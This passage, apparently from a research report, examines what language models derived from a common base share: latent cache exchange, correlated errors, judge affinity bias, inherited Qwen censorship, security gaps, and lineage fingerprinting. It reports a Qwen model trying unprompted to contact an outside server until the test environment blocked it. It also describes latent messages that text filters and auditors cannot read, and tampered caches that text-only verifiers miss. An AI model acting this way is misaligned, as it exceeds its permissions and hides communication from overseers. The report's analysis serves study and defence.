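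An agent's own reasoning is harder to record. In *AVP*'s example code, one agent works on a problem for 20 steps without writing any text, and a second agent answers from the resulting cache. An investigator who recovered that cache would still not know what the first agent concluded. A filter that searches messages for confidential data or hidden instructions would have no text to examine.

The companies could still log the identities of both agents, the session, a hash of each model's weights, the layers and positions they sent, and the cache's size, precision and digest. These records would show which data passed between which models, but not what the data meant. Liu suggests a hybrid in which a short readable statement accompanies the internal state. A digital signature can prove that the sender sent the two together, but showing that they agree in meaning is much harder. In Brito and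 Baquero's experiments, a verifier that read only the messages missed the altered caches.

### A popular model compared with a written standard

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) is a formal standard for messages between agents, which the standards body Ecma International adopted as ECMA-430 in December 2025 (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026, *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents*). Each message must include its content, format (such as text) and subformat (such as English). Each agent translates the content into whatever internal representation it uses. NLIP therefore standardises messages but not internal representations, which is roughly the opposite of what a shared base model does.

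The better-known Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) also work at the level of messages. MCP connects agents to tools and data, and A2A connects agents to one another. According to VentureBeat, the two let agents exchange messages and identify tools, but not share intent or context.

AVP comes closest to a written format for internal states, and A2A messages can carry its data. It specifies a 12-byte header, a description of the data, and the byte order, but the meaning of the numbers depends on the model's weights. Before a transfer, agents compare architecture, dimensions, and hashes of their weights and tokenizers.

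None of these details identifies siblings. Fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights, so siblings appear to be different models, and an unrelated model can have the same dimensions. When models differ, AVP can send a converted hidden state of about 6 kilobytes instead of a cache. On school mathematics problems, receivers in all three published pairings scored within one percentage point of their scores alone, so they apparently gained little from the message. Results on coding were mixed.

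| | Llama-3.1-8B as a common format | AVP | NLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The weights themselves | Written rules for packing the numbers, not for their meaning | Written message format |
| Versions | A new generation may change the whole format, and derivatives drift without a version number | Numbered versions | A dated standard |
| Conformance test | Try the particular pair on the task | Compare hashes and dimensions | Check the fields of a message |
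| Governance | Nobody maintains compatibility | One project | A committee of companies and universities |

A shared base model provides even less of the surrounding infrastructure. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) lists four things that agents from many developers need to work together safely: standard protocols, a way to register and find agents, vetting of resources, and governance. A shared base model contributes at most to the standard protocols.

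### Text between companies

There seems to be no public account of a deployed system in which one company's agent passes its internal states to another's. Moonshot's caches stay within one operator, and commercial prompt caches stay with the provider. Baser and colleagues report that a hosted service has begun to offer prefill with translated caches, which could bring customers of different companies closer to such an exchange.

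Text has strong advantages for communication between different companies' agents. People can read it, software can filter it, and it still works after either side replaces its model. The models also don't need a common ancestor. Baser and colleagues cite a Gartner forecast that more than 60 percent of multi-agent systems will combine agents from different vendors by 2028. Many of those agents will run closed models or belong to different lineages.

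*Scaling Out Superintelligence* (Pandey, 2026), written for Cisco's Outshift division, supports latent communication but proposes a protocol for it mainly within local clusters. For agents from different vendors, and for work that humans need to audit, it proposes a separate protocol that exchanges readable meaning.

Sending text instead of caches wastes computation, especially when thousands of agents read the same document. Sending the contract as text loses no information, because a document's cache contains only what the model computed from the document. But an agent's own state may include alternatives and doubts that a short message leaves out. In Brito and Baquero's experiment, the coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right (33.8 percent) when the specialists sent caches, compared with 15 (23.1 percent) when they sent text. Brito and Baquero consider this particular gain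 statistically weak, and all the agents ran the same model.

The third claim therefore holds only under narrow conditions. Two companies with sibling models could usefully exchange the cache of a long document if they shared a host or a very fast link, had tested that pair of models, and trusted each other. Even then, the shipper should send the contract as text and offer the cache as an optional extra. If the cache fails a check, the insurer can still read the contract, with a delay of about four seconds.

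## Shared errors, weaknesses and values among related models

The shipper's and the insurer's models both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, so even if their agents exchange only text, both may misread the same contract clause in the same way. Comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake. A common ancestor can also pass on security weaknesses and political leanings, with or without cache transfers.

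### Monoculture and joint failure

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It shows that monoculture can leave the decision-makers worse off when their choices affect one another, for example when companies compete for the same job candidates. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens the definition to include systems that share only some parts, as sibling models do.

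Their concern was with people who get a bad result everywhere, such as an applicant whom every company's software rejects. They call this outcome homogenization. To measure it, they divide the share of cases on which all $k$ models fail by the share that independent failures would produce:

$$H=\frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ models fail})}{P(\text{model 1 fails})\times\cdots\times P(\text{model } k\text{ fails})}.$$

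Two models that each fail on 10 percent of cases would both fail on 1 percent if their failures were independent. If they both fail on 6 percent, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 6.

The ratio of the observed joint failure rate to the rate expected if the models failed independently has a ceiling that depends on their accuracy. Two models that each fail on 10 percent of cases would both fail on 1 percent if their errors were independent, and they can't both fail on more than 10 percent, so their ratio can't exceed 10. For two models that each fail half the time, the ceiling is 2. A ratio of 2 therefore means complete overlap for the less accurate pair and fairly mild overlap for the more accurate one.

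Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with more shared parts to fail together more often. To test this for shared training data, they trained simple classifiers for related tasks on credit and census records, using either the same people's records for every task or different people's records from the same dataset. Using the same people's records usually increased joint failures, though it hardly changed the error rates.

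Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. In one experiment, two classifiers detected earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs. Their failures overlapped less when both were built on the pretrained image model CLIP than when both started from random weights. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up the same quirks of the photo collection, while CLIP had already learned from a much larger set of images.

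In the text experiments, the researchers adapted RoBERTa, an older language model, to four classification tasks. Failures overlapped most when they froze RoBERTa and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, and less when they fine-tuned the whole model, so fine-tuning can restore some diversity. A method that left 99.92 percent of the weights unchanged reduced the overlap about as much as full fine-tuning, which makes the share of inherited weights a poor guide to how much diversity returns. These experiments included no models built on separate bases, so they don't show whether such models would have failed together less often.

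### Shared wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The last three rows of the table come from their regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The accuracy row adds up their published coefficients.

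| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of a common developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a common architecture | +7.6 points | Not estimated |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Most pairs of models on these leaderboards come from different developers, but they still share far more wrong answers than chance would produce. On HELM, high accuracy increases agreement about six times as much as having the same developer. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because if the answer key is wrong on a few questions, two accurate models that both choose the right answer will appear to make the same mistake.

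Architecture is only a rough proxy for ancestry, because it groups Llama's descendants with models that only copy Llama's design. The effect among models that do share ancestry could be much larger than 7.6 points. On HELM, a Llama 3.2 vision model and the Llama 3.1 language model it was probably built on chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

Agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, was even higher, at 99.87 percent. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. The close match could result from an undeclared common origin or a mistake in how the leaderboard collected the answers.

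*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Both results suggest that a company can't get independent second opinions just by choosing two good models with different ancestors.

The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses even when a prompt has no single right answer. It reported that responses to its main example, the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this in four ways in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and all four checks contradicted the two-cluster description.

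Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline, which compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to the same prompt have something in common, and this accounts for much of the reported similarity. A smaller effect remained, and changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. If it is real and extends to models from many developers, common training data or methods would explain it better than common ancestry.

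### Rejected by every company

Kim and colleagues also tested how correlated judgements could affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions, then simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. If every company used the same model and got the same ranking, 75 percent would get none.

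Using a variety of models therefore helps greatly, but it still leaves far more people without an interview than independent choices would. The 20 percent figure overstates the harm, however, because some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected.

Economists disagree about whether monoculture harms applicants as a group. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that it can benefit applicants on average, because companies still hire about as many people and those with offers have more choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. Even if both are right, a person whom every company rejects because of the same error is still harmed.

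Companies also have some reason to avoid the most popular model. Kim and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Raghavan in which a competitor may do better by using a language model other than the most accurate one. This incentive would work against the network effects that draw developers to one base model.

### Do related models favour each other?

Developers often use one language model to grade another, and shared errors distort the grades. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a more accurate judge answers 70 correctly. Both are wrong on 25 questions and give the same wrong answer on 15 of them, so the judge marks those 15 as correct. The judge also rejects 5 correct answers on questions that it alone got wrong. The model's apparent score is 60 + 15 − 5 = 70. If the two gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions they both missed, as the two Llama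 models did, the judge would accept about 24 wrong answers and the score would be 79.

In the leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and some overrated models from their own developer by considerably more. They report that *Great Models Think Alike* also found an affinity bias in judges. A judge doesn't need to identify related models to show this bias, because in this setup it only compares their answers with its own.

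Using a judge from another lineage should reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because accurate models often agree even across lineages. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers.

These experiments don't test whether related models would cooperate, for instance by overlooking each other's misconduct or making concessions in a negotiation. Subliminal learning, in which related models pick up traits from each other's text, doesn't show that they would act together either.

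### Political censorship in Qwen

Qwen's treatment of Chinese politics allows a more direct test of inheritance, because researchers can compare the original models with ordinary derivatives and with versions retrained to remove the behaviour. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported on research into censorship in Qwen, which found, among other things, that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

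Three companies have measured Qwen models before and after changing this behaviour. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) gives results from Hirundo, which evaluates and modifies open-weight models for other organisations. Interpretic AI released a modified Qwen model at the end of October. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news article, covers Interpretic's test and another by Hirundo. In November, *Introducing Arete-27B* (Nous Research, 2026) presented a version of Qwen3.8-27B that Nous retrained "to reinforce Western values".

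| Company | Original model | Answers counted | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic | Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Censored or party-aligned answers on Hirundo's own benchmark | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | Answers with censorship, bias or propaganda on the same benchmark | 46.6% | 4.0% |
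| Nous | Qwen3.8-27B | Answers to 803 English prompts that adopt the Chinese state's account | 22% | 0.9% |

Interpretic's 86.7 percent and Nous's 22 percent are for the same model but come from very different tests. Interpretic used only sensitive questions and asked them in Chinese. Nous asked about seven broad subjects, including education and the environment, and counted an answer only if its judge could quote a phrase that took the state's side, so a plain refusal would not count.

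The effect of the modifications is less certain than the table suggests, because all three companies tested models they publish themselves. The news article reports finding no independent replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's results by 1 November. Interpretic also doesn't say which model graded the answers or whether a person checked any of them.

Common ancestry can't explain all the similarity between Chinese models. In the test by Nous Research, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash adopted the Chinese state's account in 16 percent of answers and GLM 5.3 in 15 percent, though neither comes from Alibaba. Chinese law is one likely cause, since it forbids public AI services in mainland China from generating content that incites subversion of state power. Training data is another likely cause. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude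 Opus, also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Chinese models also differ from one another. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed documented abuses (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*).

### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place

Most developers who build on Qwen aren't trying to change its politics, and their training can leave much of its political behaviour intact. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained still gave answers that followed Chinese political correctness.

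Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, describes a larger Hirundo test of 17 Qwen-based "decision models" from eight vendors. These small models decide what other AI systems may answer, search for or do. Hirundo used 496 pairs of requests, each with one request about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The bias gap is how much more strongly a model favours restricting the request about China than the other one, on a scale of 100. Hirundo then added an adapter to the Qwen part of each model and repeated the test.

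| Qwen base | Models tested | Gap before the adapter | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 1.3 and 11.0 | 0.4 and 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 11.6 to 18.1 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 11.4 to 20.4 | 2.1 to 6.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 | 12.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 10.1 to 23.1 | 4.5 to 9.7 |

OpenAI's decision model had a gap of −0.2 and Google's had 5.1, so some bias can arise without Qwen. However, 16 of the 17 derivatives had gaps at least about twice Google's.

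Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the vendors' own data. In support of this, an adapter that changed only the Qwen part removed 46 to 82 percent of the gap in every model that had much of one. The vendors' work evidently matters too, because models built on the same base differ. Among those built on Qwen3.8-27B, Cloudflare's had a gap of 10.1 and vLLM Semantic Router's had a gap of 23.1. One vendor's derivative of Qwen3.5-2B had almost no bias, while another vendor's had a gap of 11.0. The vLLM project built on three Qwen bases, and its model had the largest gap on each, so its own training or prompts probably made the bias stronger.

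Fine-tuning can also remove much more than it did in most of these models. Willison (2024) reported a user's informal test in which Dolphin, a series of models fine-tuned from Qwen 2, seemed to show little or none of Qwen 2's censorship.

### Changing a model's answers on purpose

A developer doesn't need much data to change the behaviour. According to *Arete-27B* (2026), a Korean summary of the Nous project, Nous trained on about 52.8 million tokens, counting two passes over the same examples. That is about a fifteenth of the text that CantoneseLLM's developers used to adapt Qwen3 to Cantonese. Nous used only supervised fine-tuning, with Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight model Inkling as the teacher.

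The training changed which account the model endorsed more than how many facts it stated. For each prompt, Nous took two to four required facts from a source article and scored the answer from 0 to 5, with 0 for any answer that contradicted one of those facts. With the same sampling settings for all three models, Qwen scored 2.24, Arete 2.88 and Inkling 3.96. Arete closed 37 percent of the gap between Qwen and Inkling, its teacher, and almost stopped adopting the state's account. GLM 5.3 adopted that account far more often than Arete but scored slightly higher on facts, at 3.10.

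One possible reason is that brief fine-tuning can teach a model to stop repeating an official line but can't teach it much that it didn't learn in pretraining. Arete's training and test prompts were all in English, so its results may not carry over to Chinese. In a PNAS Nexus study of 145 political questions, every model refused more often in Chinese than in English.

A derivative can inherit only behaviour that is in the weights. SpeechMap, a public research project, found signs of an extra layer of censorship in Alibaba's commercial service, according to the news article on Qwen. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers doesn't get that layer.

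### Security weaknesses and rare behaviour

Base models may also pass on security problems. In Hirundo's coding test, Qwen3-Coder built the same web service many times, with only the customer named in its instructions changing. Automated attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor, compared with 59 percent of those for a Chinese one.

After Hirundo removed the model's political alignment, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but another comparison still showed a gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo tested only one model on one task. That task had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small sample, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

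Luria goes further than the measurements in describing such results as early evidence of backdoors. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. The consulting firm Booz Allen also found flaws in code from Chinese models, but its evidence doesn't establish backdoors or deliberate insertion either, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

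Some unwanted behaviour is so rare that the developer of a derivative model would be unlikely to find it. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the Canadian AI company Cohere in which a Qwen model tried, unprompted, to contact an outside server, but the test environment blocked it. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and Cohere couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or an accident of training.

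If the behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 prompts, a developer who runs 1,000 test prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. A 95 percent chance would require about 300,000 prompts.

Hirundo, Booz Allen and Cohere ran these security tests on original models, so the results show what derivatives could inherit. Developers of derivatives would still have to check what their models did inherit. The decision models suggest that at least some unwanted behaviour survives training for an unrelated purpose.

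### One repair for many models

Common ancestry also makes such problems easier to investigate. Once Cohere had found the behaviour, it could study the problem with hundreds of samples by giving the model the start of its own earlier command. Developers of derivatives could begin with the same targeted test instead of running hundreds of thousands of ordinary prompts. Interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders can also work on a model's close relatives.

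Repairs can carry over in the same way. If one adapter per base is enough, Hirundo would need only five adapters for all 17 decision models. The repair seems to have few side effects, since no model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on a public benchmark. It reduced bias by 70 percent in Perplexity's model, but by only 46 percent in AutoTrust's two largest models, which use the same base. Leybovich suggests that AutoTrust's own additions to Qwen may carry some of the bias.

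A repair also has to reach the people who run the models. Users had downloaded the 17 original models about 1.2 million times in the previous 30 days, and publishing a corrected version doesn't update those copies. Alibaba has no list of every company that built on Qwen, and a company that fine-tuned a derivative may not know that a repair exists for its base model.

Nous argues that open weights reduce the risk of correlated failures across AI systems, because developers can adapt the models to different values. Arete's political answers support this, but its other errors may still overlap heavily with Qwen's, which Nous's test did not measure. Repairs can also create a new kind of uniformity. If all eight vendors adopted Hirundo's adapter, their products would share Hirundo's judgement of which requests about China are acceptable.

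## How to find out which models share an ancestor

A company that builds on a Qwen derivative can miss a fix for the base model because it doesn't know that the base was Qwen. Two companies that want to exchange caches may likewise not know whether their models share an ancestor. Developers usually declare what they built on, but some declarations are missing or wrong. Researchers have therefore developed ways to test ancestry from a model's weights or, less reliably, from its outputs.

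### What developers declare

The main public record of a model's ancestry is the "base_model" field in the metadata of its Hugging Face model card. Only 67 percent of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a model card. The share of derivatives with no declared parent is harder to estimate, because some of the models without a card probably have no parent.

A filled-in field can also be wrong. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that developers fill it in voluntarily and nobody checks it. Honest mistakes can happen, for instance when a third party re-uploads a model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that someone could also falsely present their own model as the parent of a successful one to gain credit.

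Some licences make ancestry visible in a model's name. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires developers who distribute a model built from Llama to start its name with "Llama". The rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, which may contain none of its weights, so the name doesn't prove descent. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen models, has no naming rule, but it requires developers to keep existing attribution notices and mark the files they changed.

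The law fills few of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but exempts most open-weight models under free licences from much of this duty. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B used at most about 0.5% as many tokens as Meta's pretraining, so it would fall far below that threshold.

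### A fingerprint from the size of the weights

A weight fingerprint is a statistic of a model's parameters that survives further training and reveals common descent. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, propose one that needs only the two models' weight files. It works as follows:

1. From every layer, take seven weight matrices: four from attention (query, key, value and output) and three from the feed-forward network.
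2. For each matrix, calculate the square root of the sum of its squared singular values:

$$t(W)=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}=\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}W_{jk}^2}.$$

3. List the results for each type of matrix in layer order, which gives seven profiles per model.
4. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its profiles to the same length by interpolation.
5. Correlate each profile with the other model's profile of the same type, then average the seven correlations.

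The second expression in the formula can be computed without the singular values. Squaring and summing the weights takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on a single token.

Suppose one type of matrix has sizes 10, 12, 15 and 11 in a four-layer model. Fine-tuning changes the last size to 12, and the new sizes have a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. An unrelated model with sizes 14, 11, 12 and 13 has a correlation of −0.60. He and Cao found that post-training also tends to multiply nearly all of a model's singular values by one common factor, and multiplying by a common factor doesn't change the correlation.

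Chen and colleagues tested 57 pairs of models. The 20 pairs with a common base scored at least 0.997. The 10 pairs of different sizes or versions within a series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.45 and 0.93, and the 27 pairs from different developers scored at most 0.62. Any threshold between 0.93 and 0.997 would therefore have separated the pairs with a common base from the rest.

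With no false alarms among 37 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or higher because the same few models appear in many of the pairs. Even a 1 percent rate would produce many false alarms for someone comparing one model with thousands of possible ancestors.

The score stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 when Chen and colleagues altered a model in common ways: quantizing it to 8 or 4 bits, setting up to 30 percent of its weights to zero, or merging two siblings. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.999 against Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it. None of the pairs tests heavy continued pretraining, which changes weights much more than ordinary post-training does.

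The fingerprint also hasn't been tested on deliberately disguised models. Someone could triple all the value weights in one layer and divide the output weights by three. The model would behave as before, but two of its seven profiles would change. Chen and colleagues mention two other recent fingerprints, GhostSpec and SELF, that use combinations of attention matrices designed to survive such changes.

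### Earlier fingerprints

Chen and colleagues also ran three older methods on the same pairs. HuRef builds its fingerprint from products of attention weights. AWM matches the layers of two models and compares their attention matrices. The Parameter Distribution Fingerprint (PDF) correlates the standard deviation of the weights from layer to layer.

| Method | Different developers | Same series, different size or version | Common base |
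|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | −0.10 to 0.38 | Not applicable | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| AWM | 0.000 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.667 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| PDF | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Chen and colleagues' size profiles | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

All four methods recognise models with a common base. The new method's main advantage is that it can often tell two models in one series from two unrelated models. Given one random pair of each kind, it ranks them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for PDF. That helps identify who made a model, but two sizes in a series may have been trained separately and have different internal coordinates. AWM is more useful for finding siblings because it leaves a much wider gap between related and unrelated models.

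AWM's scores also point to possible hidden relatives. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which Chen and colleagues classify as one series, scored 0.667, about 80 times the highest score for models from different developers. Mistral may have made Mixtral by upcycling, or copying a smaller model's feed-forward layers to create several experts and then continuing training. If so, a threshold of 0.93 on the size profiles would have missed the relationship, because the pair's profiles scored only 0.87.

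Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.084 on AWM, ten times the highest score for models from different developers but far below the score of any pair of siblings. In Khare's experiment, Qwen3-4B could use Qwen3-8B's cache surprisingly well. The AWM score is weak evidence that the two models have more in common than their brand.

### A test of independence

A similarity score doesn't show how likely the same result would be for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate this probability from the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. If two models started from separate random weights, reordering the units of one produces a model that was just as likely to arise. Its similarity to the other model should therefore be typical of such reordered copies. If $K$ is the number of copies and $r$ of them are at least as similar to the other model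 as the original is, the probability is

$$p=\frac{1+r}{1+K}.$$

If none of 99 copies matches as well as the original, $p$ is 0.01. The reasoning doesn't depend on the training data, so two unrelated models that learned from the same web pages should still test as independent. Zhu and colleagues correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models.

This exact test requires the two models to have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues also developed a version that works across architectures by matching hidden units by their activity, but its probabilities are not exact. They used it to trace how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1 8B to initialise Llama 3.2 3B. Models of different sizes can therefore belong to one lineage, which comparing their dimensions would not reveal.

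### Reconstructing a family tree

A pair of siblings can score near 1 on a fingerprint, and so can a parent and child, so a high score doesn't show whether one model descends from the other. The direction of descent doesn't matter much for exchanging caches, but it does for licences and for faults that pass from parent to child. Ogawa and colleagues describe an earlier method, MoTHer, that builds a tree from the distances between models' weights, then infers which model is the parent from the shape of each weight distribution.

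The TRACE-Edge method doesn't need the models' weights. The tester supplies a question with a fixed answer, and each model returns the probability it gives to each token of that answer. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises these probabilities for examples of that task, and the fine-tuned model's descendants should inherit most of the increase.

For a possible parent $f$ and child $m$, let $\delta_\tau$ be the average increase in log-probability per token on task $\tau$ from $f$ to $m$. The score is

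$$s(f\to m)=\delta_{(1)}-\max\left(\delta_{(2)},\,|\delta_{\min}|\right),$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two largest values and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only. If the changes are 0.50 for summarization, 0.02 for mathematics and −0.03 for translation, the score is 0.47. A grandparent would also lack the parent's training, so its changes might be 0.52, 0.40 and −0.02, for a score of 0.12. Swapping parent and child makes the first score −0.47. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

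Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees they built from Llama and Qwen models, mostly with seven models each. When they used the training examples as questions, TRACE-Edge found the right parent 74 percent of the time. With new examples from the same datasets, accuracy fell to 56 percent, compared with 32 percent for guessing that every model descends directly from the base. On the trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, it was 23 percent, worse than that guess.

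Real model collections would be harder to trace, because in this test the tester knew the base model and every fine-tuning task, all the intermediate models were present, and there were no merges. When Ogawa and colleagues instead used the distances between the weights, they recovered every link but couldn't tell which model was the parent, so comparing weights is the better method when they are available.

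### Tests that need only outputs

Model Provenance Testing, by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), checks how often two models predict the same next token, then compares that rate with the rates for models known to be unrelated. PhyloLM applies a technique from evolutionary biology to the similarity of models' outputs. It produces an unrooted tree with the models only at its tips, so it can't identify one model as another's parent.

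| Method | Access needed | What it finds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprints | Both models' weights | Common base | No errors in 57 pairs with a suitable threshold |
| Weight distances | All models' weights | Links without direction | Every link in 25 small trees |
| TRACE-Edge | Token probabilities for supplied text, and examples of each training task | Parents and children | 74% of parents with training examples, 56% without |
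| Model Provenance Testing | Predicted tokens | Whether two models are related | 90 to 95% of positive results correct, 80 to 90% of derivatives found |
| PhyloLM | Generated text | A tree without parents | Not comparable |

Tests of outputs can fail to distinguish descent from imitation, because a distilled student may closely resemble its teacher. Similar outputs could support a suspicion that a competitor copied a model's behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the two models can exchange caches.

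### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues introduced PDF in a paper subtitled "Continue Training is NOT All You Need to Steal A Model!" They argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to make its Pangu Pro MoE, rather than training the model from scratch. Their main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention-weight profiles.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and that it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code, which alone would not make Pangu a derivative, and said it had followed the licences.

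The later tests by Chen and colleagues considerably weaken the case against Huawei. On their version of PDF, 5 of the 27 pairs from different developers scored above 0.927, including Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's first 7B model at 0.956. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore too common among unrelated models to establish descent, but that doesn't show that Pangu was independent.

AWM or an independence test would be more informative. If Mixtral was upcycled from Mistral-7B, an upcycled Pangu should also score far above the 0.008 that unrelated models reach on AWM.

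### Rio 3.5 and Nex-N2-Pro

IplanRIO, the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro, released Rio-3.5-Open-397B in June 2026. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), IplanRIO described the model in its original model card as "developed by IplanRIO" and disclosed that it was post-trained from Qwen3.5-397B.

On 14 June, the Chinese developer Nex-AGI accused IplanRIO of leaving out a second source. In an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, 00INDEX, an account posting for Nex-AGI, described Rio as a direct merge of about 60 percent Nex-AGI's model and 40 percent Qwen, with no sign of further training. The model card *Nex-N2-Pro* states that Nex-AGI had built its model on the same Qwen checkpoint.

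The first evidence came when Nex-AGI removed the system prompt that identified the model as Rio and asked it 120 questions about its identity. The model named "Nex" in 95 answers and "Rio" in none. AkitaOnRails notes that this alone was weak evidence, because a model can pick up another's name from its training data.

The weights provided much stronger evidence. If Rio was a simple merge, each of its weight matrices $R$ should lie on the line between Qwen's $Q$ and Nex's $N$:

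$$R-Q\approx\alpha\,(N-Q).$$

If a weight is 1.000 in Qwen, 1.100 in Nex and 1.057 in Rio, $\alpha$ is 0.57. Two companies that post-trained Qwen separately would probably change its weights in largely unrelated directions, so no single $\alpha$ would fit. Nex-AGI reported these results, where a cosine of 1 would mean that Rio lay exactly on the line:

| Part of the model | Fitted $\alpha$ | Cosine |
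|---|---|---|
| Experts in the feed-forward layers | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Final output matrix | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear attention | 0.586 | 0.984 |

The small differences in $\alpha$ suggest that the recipe varied slightly between parts, but they hardly affect the main conclusion. AkitaOnRails judged the evidence strong without repeating the calculation.

IplanRIO changed the card about an hour after the accusation. In the new version, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, it acknowledged a merge of Nex and Qwen. It said it had also distilled the merged model from a stronger one, but had mistakenly uploaded the version without that step. IplanRIO apologised and promised to upload the right file. 财联社's *全球AI“黑马神话”一夜反转 被指套壳阿里千问* (2026), a Chinese news report, said the reversal took less than 24 hours. In Brazil, Gonçalves (2026) reported in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada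 de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* that the city had admitted an error.

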